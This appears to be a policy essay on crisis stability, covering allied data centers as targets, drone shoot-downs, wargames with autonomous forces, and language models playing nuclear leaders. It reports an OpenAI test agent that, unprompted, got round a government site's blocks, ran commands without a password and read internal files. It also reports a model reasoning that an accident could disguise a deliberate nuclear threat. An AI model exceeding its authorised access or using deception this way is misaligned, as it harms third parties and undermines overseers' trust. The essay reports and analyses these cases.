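UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* raises the further question of whether data itself can be a military objective, and notes that civilian staff could lose their protection if they took a direct part in the fighting. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets, but also wants governments and cloud companies to take precautions to keep the centers from becoming targets.

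A guarantor cannot rely on these rules to decide whether to respond, because they govern which buildings a state may hit once it is fighting, not whether it had any right to attack the host country. They apply in the same way to the aggressor and the victim. An unprovoked missile strike on the Osaka data center would be an armed attack on Japan even if the air defense software made the building a military objective. An American unit that rented servers in a Gulf data center could likewise make it a lawful target without the bank on the next floor or the host government knowing.

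### Where a data center differs from a satellite

The concept of misinterpreted warning applies fairly well to data centers. If the aircraft-tracking software in Osaka fails after an attack, Japanese officials will want to know whether an air raid is coming, and they may not have time to find out. The damage-limitation window also has a conventional version, in which a government that sees its targeting software failing site by site may fire its missiles while it can still aim them.

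A government that loses an early-warning satellite can replace its sensor in that orbit only with another satellite, whereas software can run on other machines. If Japan's air defense software restarts in Sapporo within minutes of an attack, the attack has achieved little, and Japanese officials have less reason to do anything drastic. Ukraine kept its operations going under missile attack by moving intelligence and targeting data to the cloud, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

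Work does not always move so easily to another site. In 2021, a fire at one data center in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). To move, civilian work may need spare chips and legal permission, and secret military work also needs a site with the right clearance. The military uses edge hardware because the link to other sites may fail.

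Being able to move work between data centers makes a small attack less damaging, but it may also encourage a determined enemy to begin with a large one, a danger that does not arise with satellites. An attacker who expects the software to restart in Sapporo has a reason to hit Osaka and Sapporo together, and perhaps every other site that could take over. The law might permit an attack on a backup site, since a data center that the military has firmly designated as its backup arguably has a military purpose before any military software arrives.

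The most important difference between satellites and commercial data centers on allied soil is that some satellites have a known role in nuclear warning and the data centers do not. An attack on a data center is much more likely to widen a conventional war than to start a nuclear one.

### When waiting is safer than striking

Schelling illustrated the fear of surprise attack with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each might because he thinks the other is about to. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even if each fears that the other might.

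A simple model shows how compute could affect the decision to strike first. A state in a crisis with an American ally can strike first or wait. To that state, peace is worth W, striking first is worth F and being struck first is worth S. If it thinks the other side will strike with probability p, waiting is worth (1 − p)W + pS on average. It waits as long as this is at least F, which means p is at most (W − F)/(W − S).

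The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. W is 0 throughout.

| The state's situation | F | S | It waits if p is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its military compute is spread out | −40 | −100 | 40% |
| Its military compute is at one site | −40 | −200 | 20% |
| One site, and the guarantor would punish a first strike | −80 | −200 | 40% |
| Spread out, and the guarantor would punish a first strike | −80 | −100 | 80% |

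A state that relies on compute at a single site has more to lose from being struck first, so less fear of an attack is enough to make it strike first. A security guarantee to its opponent can offset this by making a first strike worse for the attacker. Spreading the compute across several sites helps just as much, though it has drawbacks.

The compute that matters in this table belongs to the guarantor's adversary. An adversary that had put all its military computing in one vulnerable building could be more likely to attack in a crisis, although the United States would normally welcome such a weakness. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China both make their data centers harder to disable, which would reduce this danger.

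A guarantee can also raise p. Suppose the state with one site at first puts the chance of being attacked at 15 percent. It waits, because its limit is 20 percent. The United States then announces a guarantee and sends bombers to the region. This raises the limit to 40 percent, but the state now thinks the ally has become bolder, or that the United States is preparing to strike, so it puts the chance of an attack at 45 percent. Waiting is now worth −90 on average and striking first −80, so it strikes. If its estimate had risen only to 30 percent, waiting would have been worth −60 and it would still have waited.

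The guarantee could also make being struck first worse, because American forces might join in. If this lowers S to −250, the limit drops from 40 to 32 percent.

The forces behind the promise therefore matter as much as its wording. Interceptors beside a data center should raise p less than bombers would, although an adversary may worry that the interceptors would also stop its retaliation. China and Russia already have this worry about American missile defenses. A conditional promise should lower p, but only if the adversary believes the United States would withhold help from an ally that struck first.

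Kroenig and Massa's objection applies to this model too, because the model gives the state only two choices. A real government could also negotiate, disperse its forces or copy its software to another city. The model is most useful for a crisis in which leaders think they have no time for these alternatives.

### Separating or labeling military compute

Much of the confusion would go away if an adversary could tell which machines an army was using. Governments already have a legal duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks as far as feasible, and Just Security suggests several ways to do this with data centers. A military can build its own, as South Korea did. When North Korea attacked that center, civilian data and services were unaffected. A military can also use self-contained modules, like those Amazon makes for the Pentagon, and keep them away from civilian servers. If it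 has to share, it can at least avoid buildings that hold health or banking data.

Armed forces have reasons not to separate their compute from civilian systems. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centers could not match. A purpose-built military data center is also easier to identify and attack. Acton and colleagues think China may not want to separate its nuclear and conventional missile forces, because the risk of hitting a nuclear weapon may deter the United States from attacking the conventional ones. An army could similarly try to deter attacks by keeping its systems in the same building as a hospital's records, but it would then be using the hospital's patients as protection.

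Cost is another obstacle to separation, and the main one for Russia in the nuclear case. Separation does sometimes happen for more mundane reasons. Between 2017 and 2019, the US Air Force made a series of decisions to separate some nuclear satellites from non-nuclear ones, mostly because of procurement reform and bureaucratic politics.

A cheaper option would be for governments to publish a list of data centers that do no military work, much as armies mark hospitals with a red cross. The list would be harder to check than whether a hospital has patients, because inspectors would have to examine what each data center's customers were running, and neither the customers nor the intelligence agencies would like that. A government could also hide military work at a listed site. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises sparing data centers that only run consumer services, but it would be just as hard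 to verify which ones qualify.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants the United States to designate clusters that are critical to both the economy and military readiness as "National Compute Nodes" and to defend them like ports and air bases. This might help direct power transformers and air defenses to the right places. But the designation would also be an official statement that these mixed sites contribute to military action, which an enemy could cite as legal grounds for attacking them.

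Acton thinks countries should start with steps they can take alone, such as making one senior official responsible for the risk and teaching commanders how an enemy might misread an attack. The United States could also state publicly that it keeps no nuclear warning or command functions in commercial data centers on allied soil. An adversary might well believe this even without inspections, because a government that did keep missile warning systems in such a building would have a strong reason to say so, to prevent anyone from hitting it by mistake. The Pentagon might still refuse, because it would also be telling China and Russia that they could destroy these buildings without hitting anything nuclear.

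## Whether uncrewed and AI-run systems make accidental escalation likelier

Drones and AI agents can do harm that nobody ordered. A drone may lose its radio link and drift over a border, or defensive software may misidentify an airliner as a missile. These accidents differ from an attack on a shared data center, which somebody ordered even if it has unintended effects.

Taking the crew off a ship or aircraft affects the risk of war differently from letting software make its decisions. Losing an uncrewed craft kills nobody aboard, so a government has less reason to retaliate. Software that decides when to fire leaves no pause in which an officer might notice a mistake. Many craft have only one of these features. People steer most large military drones by remote control, and some crewed warships carry missile defenses that can fire by themselves.

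### Chinese drones near Japan

In September 2013 Japan sent fighters to shadow a drone, probably a Chinese BZK-005, near the Senkakus, which the US-Japan security treaty covers. A few weeks later Prime Minister Shinzo Abe approved shooting down drones that ignored warnings to leave Japanese airspace. China warned that shooting one down would be "an act of war". The Diplomat's *The Battle for the Senkakus Moves to the Skies* attributes the warning to a former Chinese commander, but the Taipei Times links it to the defense ministry, whose threats carry more weight.

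Each government could think it was being moderate. The Diplomat suggested that Chinese leaders might see an unarmed drone as a compromise, more assertive than a patrol ship but less aggressive than a fighter. Japanese leaders could tell themselves that destroying a drone would not kill a pilot. But China had mostly patrolled around the islands with a civilian maritime agency, and Japan would find it harder to treat a military drone as a police matter. Abe had also made his plan public, so ignoring the next drone would have made him look weak.

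If a Japanese fighter had shot down a drone over the islands and a Chinese fighter had then shot down the Japanese fighter, Japan could have asked for American help under the treaty. The United States would have had to decide whether to fight China over a clash that began with the loss of an unarmed drone.

Japan has not shot down a Chinese drone. In May 2017 a small drone flew over the waters around the Senkakus while Chinese coast guard ships were there. Japan sent fighters and protested, but did not fire. Chinese military drones later became common in the region, particularly between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island. In 2023 Japan loosened its rules so that its forces could fire on an intruding drone or balloon that endangered air traffic, even if they were not acting in self-defense.

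DroneXL reported that in November 2025, soon after Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan, Japan sent fighters to meet another suspected Chinese drone in that gap. It interpreted the flight as a response to Takaichi, but drones had used the route before, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

These flights suggest that both governments can tolerate drones passing close to Japanese territory. They are weaker evidence of what would happen after a first shoot-down, because Japan has not yet tested China's 2013 warning.

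### Whether losing a drone is an armed attack

In Opinio Juris' *Does Japan's Pledge to Shoot Down Chinese Drones Violate International Law?*, the legal scholar Julian Ku thought Japan and China could both obey the law as they understood it and still end up fighting, because each considers the airspace its own. But he found it hard to imagine that shooting down a drone could matter as much as shooting down a piloted aircraft.

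Ian Henderson disagreed in a comment on the article. Lawyers have long accepted that an attack on a warship is an armed attack, and he argued that this is because of the ship, not the sailors, so it would be true even if the whole crew were ashore. By the same reasoning, he thought, shooting down a military drone can be an armed attack.

A 2003 judgment of the International Court of Justice gives Henderson some support. The case dealt partly with the American response to the mine that nearly sank a frigate in the Gulf in 1988, and the court did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could justify self-defense. But that frigate had a crew, and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having one. An ally's drone boat may therefore not count as a warship, though it could still be one of the "public vessels" that the Philippine treaty covers.

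Whether the loss of a drone counts as an armed attack probably depends on the drone and what it was doing. A government that loses a large surveillance aircraft has a better case than one that loses a drone the size of a suitcase. Even with a good case, a government can choose not to call the loss an armed attack.

### What governments have done after losing a drone

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the shootdown. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) uses the contrast to introduce a theory that governments retaliate less when they lose an uncrewed aircraft, partly because they are less angry and partly because they see less need to weaken the enemy.

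On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Donald Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off. He said he had learned that the strikes might kill about 150 people, which he thought was disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump told reporters that "we had nobody in the drone" and that it would have made a big difference if there had been.

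The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not lead to war because the aircraft was a drone. That is plausible, and Trump more or less said so. But the lack of a crew may have only narrowly prevented a war in 2019, since Trump said he stopped the strikes about ten minutes before they were due.

The death of a crew does not guarantee retaliation either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people. The United States sent a large naval force to the area but did not attack.

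### An experiment with military teams

Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams to compare responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response to an incident over Dakastan, a fictional ally in a territorial dispute with its neighbor Katunia. In every version, a Katunian missile destroyed an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died.

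All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would have only a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group, which makes the result fairly good evidence from such a small experiment.

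The teams that lost a drone joked about it. One player asked where to bury the survivors, and another suggested sending Katunia a bill. The discussions of the crewed aircraft were angrier, although both sides argued mostly about preventing further attacks and protecting America's reputation.

The drone teams did respond to the attack, proposing diplomatic protests, higher alert levels and a show of force. One team wanted to send fighters to escort future drones, and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. These responses were much milder than bombing a missile site, but the escorts would have put pilots back within range of the same missiles, so the next incident could have killed someone.

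A separate survey of 158 American officers tested whether only the deaths mattered. The officers chose a response on a five-point scale from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot.

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that drones might still make a crisis worse. Repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones. A government that does not expect retaliation may also be more willing to shoot drones down, as another of his wargames showed. CSIS's analysis of the East China Sea similarly warns that a pattern of incidents involving uncrewed systems could spread to crewed ones.

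Drones could therefore make each incident less dangerous but incidents more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries shoot down two crewed aircraft in a decade, and that each incident has a 20 percent chance of starting a larger fight. The chance of at least one larger fight is 36 percent. If they use drones instead and shoot down 20, each with a 2 percent chance of starting a larger fight, the overall chance is about 33 percent. With 40 drones, it rises to 55 percent. These calculations treat each incident as independent, so they understate the risk from drones if governments lose patience as incidents accumulate.

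MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Lin-Greenberg's later book describes drones as creating "new rungs on the escalation ladder". These rungs could help a government protest without killing anyone. They also mean more small incidents in which an ally may ask its guarantor for support.

### A war in East Asia with autonomous forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the United States, Japan and South Korea faced China. All the forces made heavy use of AI and autonomous weapons. A detailed account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, gives the main moves:

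1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision system, with limited effect.
2. American and Japanese warships held an exercise around the Senkakus with their missile defenses on fully automatic. China only watched.
3. Following its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
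4. China used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan began hunting the submarines. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths of the war.
7. China fired missiles at the fleets around the Senkakus and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

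RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The term "flash war" refers to this fear, that two automated systems could react to each other so fast that the fighting would spread before anyone could stop it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash war among the risks people commonly associate with military AI.

But speed explains only part of the escalation in the Japanese account, which could have happened in a slower war too. The single destroyer confused the American players because they could not work out why a machine had recommended it. China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship carried little risk. Humans made the decision to sink the submarine, after several provocations.

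The game also seems to contradict Lin-Greenberg's finding, since the loss of uncrewed craft led to deaths. This may be because China attacked repeatedly and was trying to close Japanese ports, while Katunia shot down one drone. One game is not enough to tell.

RAND found from the game that replacing crewed systems "may not be seen as a reduced security commitment" by allies. This is surprising if soldiers act as a tripwire, because replacing them with machines should then make a guarantor look less committed. RAND also found that crewed systems may be better for deterrence, so an ally could be satisfied with American drones while its adversary took them less seriously. RAND still listed the reassurance of allies among the things that autonomy could affect, so its finding is a reason to test the question further, not to assume that allies won't mind.

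According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered escalation least likely when people make most of the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. RAND saw the most danger when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. In its wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China was closer to the second. The safer arrangement had a drawback, because China kept the initiative and mostly decided when to escalate.

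Past accidents show why machines should not decide alone when to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which can operate with little human involvement, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. These mistakes did not start a war because the victims were on the same side. An air-defense battery beside an allied data center could mistakenly shoot down a Chinese or Iranian aircraft.

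### Making a threat automatic

Players in the RAND game changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. Leaving a decision to a machine ties a leader's hands, since the leader cannot then easily back out.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea with nuclear threats. They surveyed British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO ally. In the scenario, Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of military help for Estonia. Some respondents read a vague threat, some an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons, and others an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

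Respondents found explicit threats more credible than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. Automation had some further effect in all three samples, but the evidence was "somewhat inconsistent". The public thought that automated threats were more likely to cause an accidental nuclear strike, while the members of Parliament did not. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. An automated threat from Russia might therefore have frightened Britain in the short run but led it to arm itself more heavily later.

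The survey tested an attacker trying to keep guarantors out of a war, not a guarantor automating its own promise to defend an ally. Schwartz and Horowitz say their results do not mean any country should adopt such systems. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, kept a person involved. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the country's leaders, it passed launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker.

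Automating a guarantee could create a large danger for little benefit. In the earlier credibility example, a public promise was enough to deter an attack on the site running an ally's air defenses, so automating the response would add no deterrence.

Suppose the guarantor's sensors falsely report an attack once every 50 years. An automatic system would start a war each time. If officers caught nine out of ten false alarms and the president responded to a quarter of the rest, the guarantor would start a war by mistake about once every 2,000 years, so automation would make an accidental war 40 times as likely. These numbers are again invented, and automation would do more for deterrence if the attacker otherwise thought a response was very unlikely. But shooting down an incoming missile automatically is much easier to justify than retaliating automatically against the country that seems to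 have fired it.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Armed forces are also interested in AI that advises people. Several researchers have tested how language models handle a crisis by having them play national leaders. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight fictional countries over 14 turns, with one model playing all eight. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions safely. All five models, which are now long out of date, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

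*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games totaling 329 turns, pairs of models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

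At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne also built accidents into the games. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorized act. The program disclosed the accident only to that model, not to its opponent. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games.

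The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The accidents led to all-out war because deliberate choices had already brought each crisis close to it.

Information about an accident did not always make a model more careful. In one game, Claude wrote that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent would think both moves were part of a plan.

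In the one scenario of the seven that involved allies, each leader had to worry that backing down would cause them to desert, much as American officials worried over Vietnam. But the allies were not players, so they could not ask for help or urge restraint. The results depended heavily on which models were used.

| Models in the alliance scenario | Highest level of escalation | Length |
|---|---|---|
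| Claude and Gemini | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Tactical nuclear use | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Nuclear signaling, such as alerts | 40 turns |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different stories, so the stories may explain part of the difference. Still, an AI adviser that seemed cautious in tests without deadlines could give very different advice to a president who has ten minutes to decide.

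A few newer tests suggest that the rules of the game may be partly responsible for escalation by AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) placed AI players in a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players found ways to avoid war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons in combat only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

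League and Dawson let the players set their own goals at first and write their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a list. Either difference could explain why League and Dawson's players were calmer. Their result is a good reason to doubt the 95 percent figure, but they ran each version only a few times and do not name the model they used, so it does not provide a better estimate. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format separately.

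Their result, even if it holds up, would not mean that AI advisers are safe. Governments do give their staff goals, and "settle this dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one.

### What each kind of player can show

A wargame with officers can show that a response is plausible and why players chose it, but not how likely a real war is. Lin-Greenberg notes that players know nobody will die, which may make them more willing to take risks, and that officers may care less about public opinion than elected leaders do. League and Dawson add that people who come to play a wargame usually want something to happen.

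Students and online volunteers are easier to recruit, so researchers can run enough games for proper statistics. Most of these players have never planned a military operation, though scholars disagree about how much this changes their choices.

Language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours, but repeating a game with the same model mostly measures that model's tendencies more precisely. League and Dawson also found that a model may repeat history instead of reasoning. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a Taiwan crisis could likewise be imitating the many books about nuclear strategy in its training data.

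These games are most useful for studying the models, since governments may one day take advice from them. They are much less useful for predicting what human leaders would do. Payne cites earlier work in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer versions of all the models in his own study have been out for some time, so the same tests might now produce quite different results.

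### The OpenAI agent in Australia

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents released to the Australian parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research public spending on medicine. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then tried a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The site blocked some of its requests, so it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

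An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health portal, though nobody had told it to hack anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "our models took actions we did not intend". OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

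The delays were more worrying than the damage. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened. The company told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to an address for public reports of security problems. The agency's staff did not notice the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

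Australia and the United States are close allies, and nobody treated the intrusion as an attack. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime. If the agent had entered a Chinese defense ministry server during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials would have had much more reason to suspect the American government. Tracing the intrusion to OpenAI would not have shown whether the company was acting for Washington.

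American officials could not have reassured them quickly either, because the company itself apparently did not know for weeks what its agent had done. Nor would they have been able to tell whether a denial from Washington was honest.

This scenario is conjecture, and a brief intrusion into a statistics website is far less serious than war. But an ally's data centers may run thousands of agents for American companies. A guarantor that promises to defend those data centers will have a harder time persuading an adversary that it is not involved in the agents' actions.

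### Measures against accidents

Governments already have some ways to keep accidents from escalating, but they designed most of these for crewed ships and aircraft, and for events that officials hear about quickly.

A hotline lets one government tell another that a drone has malfunctioned. The United States and China have had a defense telephone link since 2008, and Japan and China opened one in 2023. But China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023. Governments tend to cut off such contact when relations are bad, which is when they most need it. In the Australian case, a hotline would have been useless until OpenAI discovered what had happened.

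In 2014 more than 20 navies, including those of the United States, China and Japan, agreed on a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It sets out how ships should signal each other and discourages actions such as aiming weapons or fire-control radar. The code is voluntary and does not cover coast guards, which do most of the patrolling around the Senkakus. It also has no special rules for uncrewed craft.

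Such rules could require a drone boat to show by radio or lights whether a person is controlling it, and give other ships a way to contact that person. Governments could also agree to return drones they seize, as China returned one in 2016, and to consult before retaliating for the loss of a drone. China might not want to promise to consult first, since uncertainty about its response may keep Japan from shooting at its drones.

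Britain, France and the United States said in 2022 that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should make that decision. Their agreement was a statement, not a treaty, and included no means of inspection. Biden left office two months later. Russia was not part of either commitment.

Even if everyone kept these promises, a president could still depend on AI to warn of an attack, list the possible responses and advise on which to choose. Payne's results suggest testing such advisers under time pressure, with accidents, and with the option to make a concession. Leaders would also need to hear from people who had formed their views without the AI's help.

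**Limits on automatic fire.** A guarantor that puts air defenses around allied data centers could let the defenses fire automatically only at fast-moving objects heading for the site, and require a person to approve any other shot. It could also publish the boundaries of the defended area so that foreign pilots know to stay away. The defenders would respond somewhat more slowly to a large group of drones, but they would be less likely to shoot down an airliner. A person should always decide separately whether to strike whoever launched the drones, because a stray drone and a deliberate attack can look the same from the ground.

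**Faster reports from companies.** The Medicare breach gave the Australian government another argument for the AI safety law it hopes to introduce in 2027. Requiring companies to report unauthorized actions by AI agents within days would help governments explain an accident while the explanation could still matter. The requirement would work better if companies also monitored their agents closely enough to notice such actions.
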